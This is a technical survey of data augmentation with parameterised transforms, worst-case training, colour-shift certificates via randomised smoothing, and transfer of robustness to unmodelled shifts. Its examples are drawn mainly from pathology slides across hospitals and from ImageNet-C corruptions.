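# Data augmentation with parameterised transforms and robustness to shifts nobody has modelled

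## Transforms, shifts and guarantees: the background

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples along with the originals. An engineer whose photographs of road signs were all taken at noon might darken copies of them by varying amounts, keep the same labels, and train a classifier on the enlarged set, hoping it will also work at dusk. The technique takes little effort, and most image-recognition systems use it. Its guarantees are less clear, because the conditions in which a model is used after release, such as with another camera or in another hospital, may not match any alteration its makers thought of.

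Most of these alterations are parameterised transforms, which are functions T(x, θ) whose parameters θ determine how, and how much, the input x changes. In the simplest case, brightness, the input is an image made of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and T(x, θ) adds θ to every pixel and clips the result to that range. At θ = 0.2 a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.7, and at θ = 0 nothing changes. Severity is how far the parameters move an input from its original state, here |θ|, and the severity budget is the largest severity the engineer allows during training. The transform does not change the label y, and *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) writes the operation as a map from (x, y) to (f(x), y).

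Some transforms have a known formula. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, give rotation by an angle as an example. No formula turns an image of a sunny street into a snowy one, so for weather they train a generative network on unlabelled images and use its adjustable inputs as the transform's parameters. The severity of the transform is then harder to interpret, because these inputs have no natural unit such as degrees.

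### Average loss and worst-case loss

The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: training to minimise average loss on the training data. With n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model f with weights w and a loss ℓ that grows with the size of the mistake, ERM picks the w that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

The wider term "base model" means the model or training setup to which researchers add augmentation and against which they measure its gain. It may be a small network trained from scratch with ERM or a large pretrained one. If its training recipe already includes some cropping and flipping, the gain is measured over that recipe, not over ERM without augmentation.

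Augmentation in its common form replaces each example's loss by an average over random parameters. If π is the distribution from which training draws θ, the objective becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(T(xᵢ, θ); w), yᵢ)], with θ drawn from π.

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) point out in *The geometry of invariant learning* that computing this expectation exactly is often infeasible, so practitioners average over a finite number of transforms drawn for each example. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) accordingly treat augmentation in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* as simply ERM on a transformed dataset.

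The alternative is to train on the most damaging parameters within the budget. Writing s(θ) for severity and B for the budget, the objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(f(T(xᵢ, θ); w), yᵢ), the maximum running over all θ with s(θ) ≤ B.

Robey and colleagues take this form from adversarial training, which uses tiny additive noise instead of a natural change such as lighting.

The two objectives can rank the same models in opposite order. Suppose one classifier has a loss of 0.1 at nine of ten equally likely brightness levels and 2.0 at the tenth, and another has a loss of 0.4 at all ten. The first has a lower average loss (0.29 against 0.4) but a much higher maximum. Average-loss training tolerates a rare failure if low losses at the other settings offset it, whereas worst-case training accepts higher losses at those settings to remove the failure. The average also depends on how often each θ occurs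 in training, while the maximum depends only on the range of θ.

The maximum is hard to find in practice. For rotations and translations, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) uses a rough search that draws ten random transforms of an example and trains on the one with the highest loss. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) links the average-loss and worst-case objectives by rewriting the maximum as an expectation under a distribution over transforms that depends on the example and the current model. Worst-case training can then be seen as average-loss training that concentrates its sampling on the transforms the model currently gets wrong.

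It also matters whether the worst-case θ is chosen separately for each image or once for the whole dataset. Robey and colleagues choose it for each image. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) considers the single transform that does the most harm when applied to every image. This dataset-wide worst case is never worse than the per-image one. A scanner with a colour cast puts roughly the same cast on every slide, so the dataset version describes a change of hospital more closely, while the per-image version also guards against variation that such a change cannot produce.

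### Modelled and unmodelled shifts

A modelled shift is a change between training and deployment data that the chosen transforms can reproduce within their severity budget, and any other change is an unmodelled shift. With the brightness transform above and a budget of 0.2, a camera that raises every pixel by 0.15 produces a modelled shift. A camera that raises every pixel by 0.3 produces an unmodelled shift, and so does motion blur of any strength. Whether a shift is modelled therefore depends on the transforms and budget used in training.

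Even a rich collection of transforms can leave some shifts unmodelled, because a transform that produces the right inputs may not preserve their labels. Montasser and colleagues cite Brenier's theorem, by which (under mild assumptions) some map turns any given distribution of inputs into any other. But that map could carry images of tumours to where images of healthy tissue used to lie, so Montasser and colleagues have to assume separately that their transforms leave labels unchanged. For the hand-designed transforms that people use in practice, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, make the more modest claim that performance depends on how well the transforms approximate the process that generates the images.

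A site or acquisition shift is a change in data that comes from a different institution, patient population, instrument or recording protocol. Several of these can change at once, as when a laboratory trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from hospital A and installs it at hospital B.

Technicians dye tissue before anyone looks at it, and the stain differs between hospitals. *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023) reports that no universal procedure exists because pathologists have different preferences. Scanners differ as well, and *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021) lists colour and sharpness among the things that vary between devices. Hospital B may also compress its image files more heavily, which smooths away fine texture. The patients differ too. In the breast images compared in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable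 model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in the test data from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory, where patients were also younger, and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD.

A colour transform can imitate the stain, up to its budget. A blur transform covers a scanner at B that is less sharp than the one at A, but not a sharper one, because blurring only removes detail. Re-saving the training images at lower quality imitates the compression. But no change to the pixels in A's slides can imitate B's patient population. If the only difference is the share of malignant cases, the remedy is something other than a transform. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls differences in prevalence easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models, but adds that what really varies is the prevalence of the causes of disease, which is messier.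 And if the pathologists at B grade borderline tissue by another standard, the same image needs a different label there. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this annotation shift, and no transform of the input can address it.

So the transforms model some parts of the move from A to B, but not the whole. Even the parts that have a transform may not be covered in combination, if training applied colour and blur one at a time and B's slides are both paler and blurrier. *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* goes further and mentions differences between laboratories that people cannot describe at all. Methods usually treat whatever they leave out as constant. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) do this explicitly in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, where they split the data distribution into factors that shift, which they model,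 and factors that they assume stay fixed.

### When the label stays the same

Copying the label onto an altered input is safe only if the alteration leaves the right answer as it was. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, state the condition in probabilities. In the notation used here, T is label-preserving within a budget B if

P(y | T(x, θ)) = P(y | x) for every label y and every θ with s(θ) ≤ B.

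A weaker version requires only that the most probable label stay the same. Suppose a patch of tissue is cancerous with probability 0.95 given the sharp image and 0.70 given a blurred copy. Blurring removes some of the evidence, so it breaks the strict condition, but it satisfies the weak one because "cancer" is still the most probable label. Ordinary augmentation can handle this blur. If 70% of the patches that look like this one when blurred are labelled "cancer", a model that minimises a standard loss such as cross-entropy will learn to answer 70%. Consistency training, which Yang and colleagues compare with ordinary augmentation, penalises a model for representing an original and its altered copy differently. In its strictest form it forces the same confidence on both, so the model is too sure of the blurred patch, not sure enough of the sharp one, or both. Its accuracy need not suffer,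 but a doctor who relies on the stated probability will be misled. The two versions coincide when every input has one certain label. Shao and colleagues work in that setting and require a labelling function h with h(gx) = h(x) for every transform g.

As *CovFedAvg* (2026) points out, a transform that keeps each example's label can still change P(y | x), the relation between what the instrument records and the answer. Suppose that at hospital A dark patches (mean brightness below 0.5) are cancerous and light ones healthy, and that hospital B's scanner adds 0.2 to every pixel. A cancerous patch with brightness 0.4 at A would then have brightness 0.6 at B. Its diagnosis is the same, but 0.6 meant "healthy" at A, so a model that uses only brightness cannot be right at both hospitals. Yang and colleagues' definition excludes such a transform, because it compares the probabilities of labels at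 x and at T(x, θ) under the same distribution.

It is unclear how often real transforms meet either condition. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) calls it unrealistic to assume that every transform preserves the class of every input. It assumes instead that a transform may ruin an input but will not move it into another class.

A budget on transform severity can be too small or too large. If it is too small, it doesn't cover the real shift. A model trained on brightness changes up to 0.2 may still work at 0.3, but nothing in its training ensures it. If the budget is too large, the label no longer fits the image. At θ = 1 the brightness transform turns every image white, and *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) gives the case of a vertical shift so strong that the object leaves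 the picture. Rotation can also make the label wrong while the image stays legible. Bouyahia and colleagues use the handwritten digits 6 and 9 as an example, since half a turn makes one into the other. An 8 is still an 8 after the same rotation. Because the safe range differs from input to input, a single budget for the whole dataset has to be small enough for the input with the narrowest safe range.

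A good budget may not exist. If labels hold only up to a severity of 0.3 and the new scanner's shift has a severity of 0.5, any budget large enough to cover the scanner also allows transforms that make labels wrong.

Bouyahia and colleagues formalise this trade-off by bounding the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the augmented training set. The bound is a sum of three terms. The first grows with the divergence between the original and augmented data, the second with the model's dependence on its particular training examples, and the third with its dependence on which transforms were drawn during training. Stronger transforms can reduce the dependence on individual examples, but they increase the divergence and the sensitivity to the draw, so moderate strength is best in this analysis. However, the analysis assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old.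 If a model will be used at another hospital, moving away from the original distribution may help, and the best strength for ordinary test data need not be the best there.

A limit on severity also keeps the worst case believable. Thams and colleagues describe a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. If testing habits can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, and preparing for that would be wasted effort.

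### Three things called a guarantee

People who write about robustness use "guarantee", or words close to it, for claims of quite different kinds.

One kind of guarantee is a theorem about a set of shifts. Montasser and colleagues prove that if a learner minimises its worst-case error on enough training examples, then with high probability its error under every transform in the chosen set is at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the worst-case error of the best model in the class and ε is a small margin. The number of examples needed grows with the combined complexity of the models and transforms, and with 1/ε². The result is strong because it holds for any data distribution, but if the best available model errs on 30% of cases under its worst transform, the theorem only bounds the error at about 30%. It does not cover transforms outside the set. A certificate, meaning a proved lower bound on accuracy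 for every shift in a stated set, has the same limit.

Coverage is the probability that a new case's measured parameters fall inside the range used in training. Suppose someone measures the brightness offset at 19 hospitals and trains on the range from the lowest to the highest. If a twentieth hospital comes from the same pool, its offset is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all twenty, so the chance that it falls inside the range is 18 in 20. Coverage doesn't measure accuracy inside that range or account for anything that nobody measured. The assumption of a common pool is also fragile. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) warns that it will be difficult to account for all the variation that future scanners may produce, and that worn parts or a software update can alter the images at a hospital where the model already runs.

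Another claim is the measured gain on held-out data, which is the difference in accuracy between the augmented model and its base model on examples not used in training. Of these claims, only this one can cover unmodelled changes, because data from a real second hospital contain all of them, including those nobody has named. But the gain holds only for the hospitals in the test, so held-out slides from the training hospital are no evidence about any other hospital.

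A theorem and a coverage statement can be combined. If a theorem guarantees at least 80% accuracy at every θ in a range, and a new hospital's θ falls in that range with probability 0.9, then the model reaches at least 80% accuracy there with probability at least 0.9. This assumes that θ captures everything that differs between the two sites, which is hard to accept for hospital B given its patients, compression and grading habits.

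Much therefore depends on whether training against modelled shifts also improves accuracy under unmodelled ones (its reach). The theorem and the coverage statement, by construction, do not address this question, and only tests on data from unfamiliar sources can answer it. It is also unclear how strong a transform can be before the correct label changes, and whether anyone can set the severity budget before seeing data from the new site. The gain from augmentation also depends on the base model. A large model pretrained on broad data (a foundation model) may already handle most of the variation that augmentation would supply, and a gain measured on a weak base model would then overstate the gain for a strong one.

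## Colour-shift certificates: what can be proved

For some changes in colour, one can prove before any new data arrive that a model's accuracy cannot fall below a stated level. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) do this for shifts in colour balance, hue, brightness and saturation. Ordinary augmentation applies random transforms only during training. Their method also applies them at prediction time, and the proof depends on this. Training affects the bound only by setting the accuracy from which it starts.

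### Colour shifts that add up

A colour shift with parameters θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B) multiplies an image's red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then divides everything by the largest resulting value so that the maximum is 1 again. Before the division, θ = (1, −1, 0) doubles red, halves green and leaves blue unchanged. With θ = (1, 1, 1), the image stays the same because the division undoes the doubling. The transform changes the balance between colours but not the overall brightness.

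Two colour shifts in a row are equivalent to one whose parameters are their sum:

T(T(x, θ₁), θ₂) = T(x, θ₁ + θ₂).

Kumar and colleagues call this property additive composability. It holds here because multiplying by 2ᵃ and then by 2ᵇ is the same as multiplying by 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, and dividing once at the end gives the same result as dividing after each step. The clipped brightness transform described earlier lacks this property. A pixel of 0.9 brightened by 0.2 clips to 1, and darkening it by 0.2 then gives 0.8, not 0.9. Kumar and colleagues' own brightness transform rescales the image instead of clipping it.

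The distance between two images is the length of the shortest θ that turns one into the other. Doubling red alone corresponds to θ = (1, 0, 0), which has length 1, but θ = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) produces the same image and is shorter, so the distance is its length, about 0.82. Two images that differ by a strong colour cast can have very different values at every pixel and still be close by this measure.

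### The bound and its numbers

Before each prediction, the method draws a random δ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each of the three parameters. The model then classifies T(x, δ) instead of x. This is a form of randomised smoothing, a family of methods that add random changes to an input so that the result depends less on its exact form. Many of these methods take a majority vote over thousands of random copies. Kumar and colleagues use a single copy per image and average the accuracy instead. The smoothed accuracy is the probability of a correct answer over all images and draws of δ.

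Suppose a new camera shifts an image by θ. The model now classifies T(T(x, θ), δ), which by additive composability is T(x, θ + δ). The only change is that the random parameters are centred on θ instead of 0. If θ is small compared with σ, the two distributions overlap heavily, and the model mostly receives versions of the image that it could have received without the shift.

The total variation distance measures how little the two clouds overlap. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Since "the model answers correctly" is one such event, the chance of a correct answer on this image cannot fall by more than this distance, whatever the network. For these normal distributions, the distance equals erf(‖θ‖ / (2√2 σ)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1.

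To get from one image to a dataset, pair each original image with a shifted image that has the same label, and choose the pairs so that the average distance is as small as possible. This smallest average is the Wasserstein distance, ε. Some images may move further than others, but the erf curve flattens as it rises, so an uneven shift cannot cost more than an even one with the same average. The result is

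accuracy on the shifted data ≥ smoothed accuracy on the original data − erf(ε / (2√2 σ)).

For a model with 90% smoothed accuracy, the formula gives these values:

| Average shift ε | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 90% |
| σ/2 | 19.7 points | 70.3% |
| σ | 38.3 points | 51.7% |
| 2σ | 68.3 points | 21.7% |

At about 2.6σ the guarantee drops to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing on ten equally common classes. Someone also has to choose ε by judgement or estimate it from measurements at several sites.

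A larger σ makes the guarantee decline more slowly as the shift grows, but the model must also classify more heavily recoloured images, which can lower its smoothed accuracy before any shift. For a shift of ε = 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 cuts the largest possible loss of accuracy from 38.3 to 19.7 points. The change is worthwhile if it lowers the smoothed accuracy by less than 18.6 points.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They estimated the smoothed accuracy from 100,000 samples and used the lower end of a 99.9% confidence interval in the bound. This took about 25 seconds. In one colour experiment they set σ to 10. With that much noise, the multipliers for red and green differ by a factor of more than 700 in half of all draws, so a single colour usually dominates the image.

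A more drastic kind of randomness removes the dependence on ε. It picks one colour channel at random, rescales it so that its largest value is 1, and sets the other two to zero. Since a colour shift only rescales channels, the outcome is the same with or without the shift. The certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any finite size. For hue, rotating all colours by a random angle around the full colour circle has the same effect, with a certified accuracy of 87.9%. In both cases, accuracy roughly increased with the strength of the random transforms used in training, so augmentation improved the certified result. But the guarantee comes from discarding the information that the shift would alter. This does little harm if the task is to tell a ship from a horse, but could do much more if colour helps to identify diseased tissue.

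Kumar and colleagues also measured two models without smoothing, one trained with random transforms and one without. They tested both under random shifts, which are milder than the worst case. The smoothed model's certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the model trained without transforms. For small shifts it was close to the augmented model's measured accuracy, and for hue the two were almost equal. Augmentation alone thus gave much of the practical benefit in this experiment, though the certificate required smoothing at prediction time.

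### Images that no colour shift connects

Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two images to infinity if no colour shift turns one into the other or if their labels differ. If a new scanner blurs every slide slightly, ε is infinite, because no colour shift blurs an image. Then erf(ε / (2√2 σ)) is 1 and the bound becomes accuracy ≥ 90% − 100%, which is true of any model. The 87.1% certificate also fails, because it holds only for finite ε.

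If even one slide in a thousand is blurred in a way the colour transforms cannot reproduce, the average distance becomes infinite. The proof can be adapted by counting every such unreachable image as a complete loss of accuracy. If a fraction p of the images is unreachable and the rest move by ε on average, accuracy falls by at most p + (1 − p) · erf(ε / (2√2 σ)). With p = 0.05 and ε = σ/2, a smoothed accuracy of 90% is guaranteed to remain at least about 66.2%. This bound is useful if a few slides are out of focus, but not if the scanner makes all of them unreachable. Differences between patient populations also count towards p. If 40% of cases are malignant at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, at least a tenth of the images cannot be matched to one with the same label at the other hospital.

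ε is also hard to measure by comparing slides from the two hospitals, because the slides show different patients' tissue, and a colour shift can't account for that difference. The certificate concerns A's slides as they would look in B's colours, so the most direct way to measure ε is to scan the same slides on both machines.

Ordinary pixel distance avoids the infinities, and Kumar and colleagues also apply their theorem to it, with random noise on the pixels. But visible changes then correspond to very large distances. Adding 0.1 to every value of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels moves it by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Even with σ = 1, enough noise to obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1, the largest loss the theorem allows is more than 99 points. Measuring distance in colour parameters allows useful certificates for strong colour shifts, but those certificates don't cover any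 other kind of change.

### Certificates for one image, and why rotation is harder

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, certify individual predictions. Their smoothed classifier gives the answer that the underlying model most often gives over random versions of the image, and the certificate is a proof that this answer stays the same for every parameter in a stated range. If the noise is Gaussian and the parameters add up, the range extends to a radius of

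r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the leading answer, p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Position* (2025) gives this formula for noise added to pixels. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 1.28σ.

The theory is simplest for transforms that Li and colleagues call resolvable. A transform is resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with other parameters, and if those parameters depend smoothly and reversibly on the parameters of the second application. Gaussian blur is resolvable, and the squares of its radii add up, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a blur of radius 5. A joint change of brightness and contrast, e^k(x + b), is also resolvable, but its brightness parameters do not simply add up. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂,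 b₂) gives a combined brightness parameter of b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂.

Rotation is not resolvable because images consist of pixels on a grid. After a turn of 15°, most points of the image fall between grid positions, so the software fills each new pixel with a weighted average of nearby original pixels. A second turn of 15° repeats the averaging, so the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30°, and no rotation angle reproduces it exactly. This difference is the interpolation error, and scaling has the same problem.

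Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker property. A transform is differentially resolvable if a resolvable transform can bridge the gap between any two of its outputs. For rotation the bridge is plain addition: the image at 12.3° is the image at 12° plus whatever pixel differences remain. To certify a range of angles, they proceed as follows:

1. They choose closely spaced angles in the range and rotate the image to each.
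2. They add random noise to the pixels of every rotated copy and compute the radius r within which the smoothed answer is safe.
3. They compute an upper limit on how far, in pixel distance, the image at any intermediate angle can be from the nearest rotated copy.
4. If that limit is smaller than the smallest r, and every copy gets the same answer, the answer holds at all angles in the range.

One example for CIFAR-10 uses 556 angles. With up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, one image could take more than five million runs of the classifier, although early stopping usually reduces this considerably.

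On 500 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection than CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared certified accuracy with the accuracy that remained after a search for damaging parameters:

| Transform and range | Smoothed model, certified | Smoothed model, measured | Ordinary model, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 6 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
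| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certified value is within about one point of the measured value, and the smoothed model is far better than the ordinary model. The gap between certified and measured values is wider for rotation and scaling. Under scaling, the ordinary model is more accurate than the smoothed one, so a model with a certificate can do worse in practice than one without.

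Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certificate. This certificate holds even if each image gets its own worst parameter within the range, but it does not cover an image that moves outside the range. The certificate for a distribution limits only the average shift, so some images may move very far if others stay put, but it does not apply to any particular patient. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, all the additional errors could fall on the same group of people. Because the method uses a single random copy, a second run might also give the same slide a different answer.

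### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work improves certificates for single images. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls randomised smoothing the state of the art in certification because it works with large networks of any design. However, one certificate typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of the image, and it has a small probability of being wrong because it relies on sampling. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, want certainty for systems that detect runways during landing. They enclose the value of each pixel between two straight lines that hold for every angle in a range, then verify that no image between these lines changes the network's answer. Their main advance is a speed-up of up to 526 times. The lines also have to be tight. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional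 Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that an earlier approach that builds the transform into the network often produces bounds too loose to be informative.

Results for changes of camera angle are still weak. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests networks from a verification competition. When the camera rolls by up to 5°, which amounts to rotating the picture, 61% of handwritten-digit cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases are provably robust. When it tilts up or down by the same amount, these fall to 5% and 10%. For a set of traffic signs, no case was proved robust under any of the six camera movements, but the verifier ran out of time 178 times, and a case without a proof may still be robust.

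Some researchers learn the transform from data instead of writing a formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes certificates that cover every image a generative model can produce within a given range. This extends certification to changes such as weather, but the guarantee depends on how well the generative model captures the real shift, and the classifiers it can verify are smaller than the popular ones. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) smooths a classifier of radar images over synthetic views. It measures higher accuracy both with and without attacks, but does not prove these gains.

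Certificates for whole distributions seem to have received less attention. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that the error on new data is at most the error on the original data plus ρ · L, where ρ is the Wasserstein distance between the original and new inputs and L is a limit on how fast the loss can change as the input changes. With ordinary pixel distance, the brightness change of 0.1 discussed above gives a ρ of about 5.5. Because the loss is between 0 and 1, the bound can be informative only if L is below about 0.18. Kumar and colleagues avoid such limits because these become extremely large for deep networks.

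There also appears to be a gap in the proof. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that the relation between images and labels is the same in both datasets, but then compare the losses at two different images as if both had the same label. For example, a model that answers "cancer" for every image has an L of 0 because its output never changes, so the bound implies that its error is no higher on new data. But its error would rise from 50% to 100% if half the original images showed cancer and none of the new ones did. The argument works if each image keeps its label as it moves, and Kumar and colleagues define their distance so that this holds.

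The 2022 bound still seems to be the most usable one for colour shifts across a whole dataset, but it applies only to shifts that the transform can produce.

### Learning against a class of transforms

The certificates above apply to an existing model. Montasser and colleagues instead ask how much data a learner needs to find a model that does well under every transform in a class. They choose the model with the lowest worst-case error on the training examples and show that its worst-case error is close to OPT, the lowest available.

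The amount of data depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. A threshold on a line ("positive above t") has VC dimension 1, because it can label one point either way but cannot make the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Montasser and colleagues consider the class H∘T, which contains every combination of first applying a transform from T and then a model from H. To come within a margin η of OPT with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of examples on the order of

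(VC(H∘T) + log(1/δ)) / η².

With that many examples, every model's training error under every transform is close to its true error, so the comparison is reliable.

Some transforms do not raise the VC dimension when combined with the models. If H consists of thresholds and T moves points along the line, each combination is another threshold, so the VC dimension stays at 1. Similarly, if a model's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, applying a linear image transform such as masking first only replaces W with another matrix. Montasser and colleagues include convolutional networks in this case, but a convolutional layer cannot represent every matrix, so the argument does not directly apply to it. Other transforms can raise the VC dimension without limit. For any number k, Montasser and colleagues construct models with VC dimension 1 and transforms that raise the combined dimension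 to at least k.

Ordinary augmentation, meaning training once on all transformed copies, is enough if some model in the class makes no errors under any of a finite set of transforms. If no such model exists, this training minimises the average error and can leave one transform with a high error. For that case, Montasser and colleagues train repeatedly and give more weight to transforms on which the models do badly. Their guarantee requires 8 ln(N) / η² rounds for N transforms and a margin of η, or about 14,700 rounds for 100 transforms and a margin of 0.05.

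When one transform is difficult, minimising the worst-case error can fail to separate a good model from a bad one. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which one model has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transforms, and another has 49% under all three. Both have the same worst-case error, so the learner may return the second. They therefore also analyse a rule that maximises the number of transforms with low error, but it gives no guarantee for the remaining transforms.

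The guarantee holds only for a class of transforms fixed in advance, and it becomes worthless if that class contains all maps. Such a class would cover every shift in the inputs, because every shift is a transform by Brenier's theorem, given the mild assumptions mentioned earlier. But suppose a model labels some image *a* "cancer" and some image *b* "healthy". One of the maps sends every cancerous image to *b* and every healthy image to *a*, and under that map the model is always wrong. Only a model that gives every image the same answer avoids this. If half the cases are cancerous, the lowest achievable worst-case error is therefore 50%, which the learner reaches by ignoring the images. The combined VC dimension is also infinite, so no finite number of examples is enough for the theorem to apply.

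Allowing only maps that preserve the correct label would remedy this, but it would require knowing the correct labels of the images at the new hospital. Brenier's theorem concerns only the images, so even if a label-preserving map exists, a learner cannot use the theorem to identify it.

### Perfect under every colour shift, wrong at the next hospital

A colour certificate may imply little about other changes, as a constructed example shows. In the example, the sharpness of a patch of tissue is the largest difference between neighbouring pixels in its red channel, divided by the largest red value. At hospital A, every cancerous patch has a sharpness of 0.8 and every healthy patch 0.2, because the hospital scans suspected tumours on a better machine. A classifier labels a patch "cancer" whenever its sharpness is above 0.5.

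This classifier is right on every patch at A. A colour shift multiplies all red values in a patch by the same positive number, which cancels out in the ratio, so the classifier is also right under every colour shift of any finite strength. Colour augmentation cannot expose the problem, because the classifier gives each recoloured copy the same answer as the original, and its average and worst-case errors are both zero. In the theory of Montasser and colleagues, OPT is also zero, and this classifier attains it. Nothing in training favours a model that uses the shape of the cells instead.

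Hospital B buys a new scanner whose autofocus works well on healthy tissue but fails on dense tumours. Cancerous patches now have a sharpness of 0.2 and healthy ones 0.8, and the classifier is wrong every time. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues still holds, because the accuracy it guarantees here is 0%. No colour shift changes the sharpness of a patch, so the distance between the two datasets is infinite and the guaranteed accuracy is 100% − 100% = 0%.

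Adding strong blur to the training transforms would reveal the fault, because a blurred cancerous patch would fall below the threshold. But the same construction works with any feature that happens to separate the classes at A and that the enlarged set of transforms leaves unchanged, such as a mark that one of A's scanners stamps in the corner of its images.

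## Unfamiliar image corruptions: how far the gains carry

No theorem discussed so far limits how much a transform not used in training can harm a model's performance, but researchers can measure the harm by training a model with some transforms and testing it with others. A common test set is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities. They fall into four types: pixel noise, blur, synthetic weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Researchers usually train without these 15 corruptions and report the error rate averaged over all of them.

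A corruption can be familiar to a model even if it was not among the training transforms. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this with motion blur on CIFAR-10 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several models on images made by overlaying randomly transformed copies of each training image, using one type of simple transform per model. None of the transforms was a blur, but models trained with geometric transforms, such as shifting the image sideways, did much better on blurred test images than a model trained on clean images. Models trained with colour transforms did no better than the model trained on clean images.

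The overlaying explains the difference. Averaging five copies of a photograph, shifted horizontally by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels, produces a horizontal blur five pixels long, except at the edges. The training images therefore contained something very close to motion blur, even though it wasn't on the list of transforms.

### Minimal sample distance

To test whether such similarity explains the gains in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure it. Pixel values are a poor guide, because two patterns of random noise can look alike and still differ at every pixel. They instead used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only default augmentation. This layer turns an image x into a list of numbers f̂(x). They describe a transform t by the average change it makes to these numbers over a sample of images:

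f(t) = E[f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

An augmentation scheme is a distribution p_a over transforms, and so is a corruption, p_c, since each noise pattern is a new draw. The simplest way to compare the two is to take the distance between their means, ‖E[f(a)] − E[f(c)]‖. Minimal sample distance (MSD) instead draws a finite set A of transforms from the augmentation scheme and uses only the one closest to the average corruption:

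d_MSD(p_a, p_c) = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖, the minimum running over all a in A.

Suppose f(t) has only two coordinates and the average corruption lies at (10, 0). One scheme draws half its transforms at (10, 0) and half at (0, 10), while another draws all of them at (5, 5). Both schemes have their mean at (5, 5), about 7.1 from the corruption. But the first scheme has an MSD of 0, because half the transforms it trains on are near copies of the corruption, while the second has an MSD of about 7.1.

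The near copies can be much rarer than that and still keep error low. Mintun and colleagues trained models on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which inserts stray extreme pixels, and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until there was almost no impulse noise in the training mixture, probably because networks are good at memorising rare examples. MSD also stayed low, but the distance between means grew steadily as the share of impulse noise fell. A scheme that helps with many different corruptions usually has a mean far from each of them, so the distance between means is misleading for the schemes that matter most.

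In their main experiment, Mintun and colleagues made 512 augmentation schemes, one from each subset of nine simple transforms (five geometric and four of colour). They trained a model with each scheme and measured its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption. They also calculated each scheme's MSD to each corruption from 100,000 sampled transforms. For each corruption, they then compared MSD with error across the schemes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the schemes by MSD also sorts them by error. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur and 0.65 for snow.

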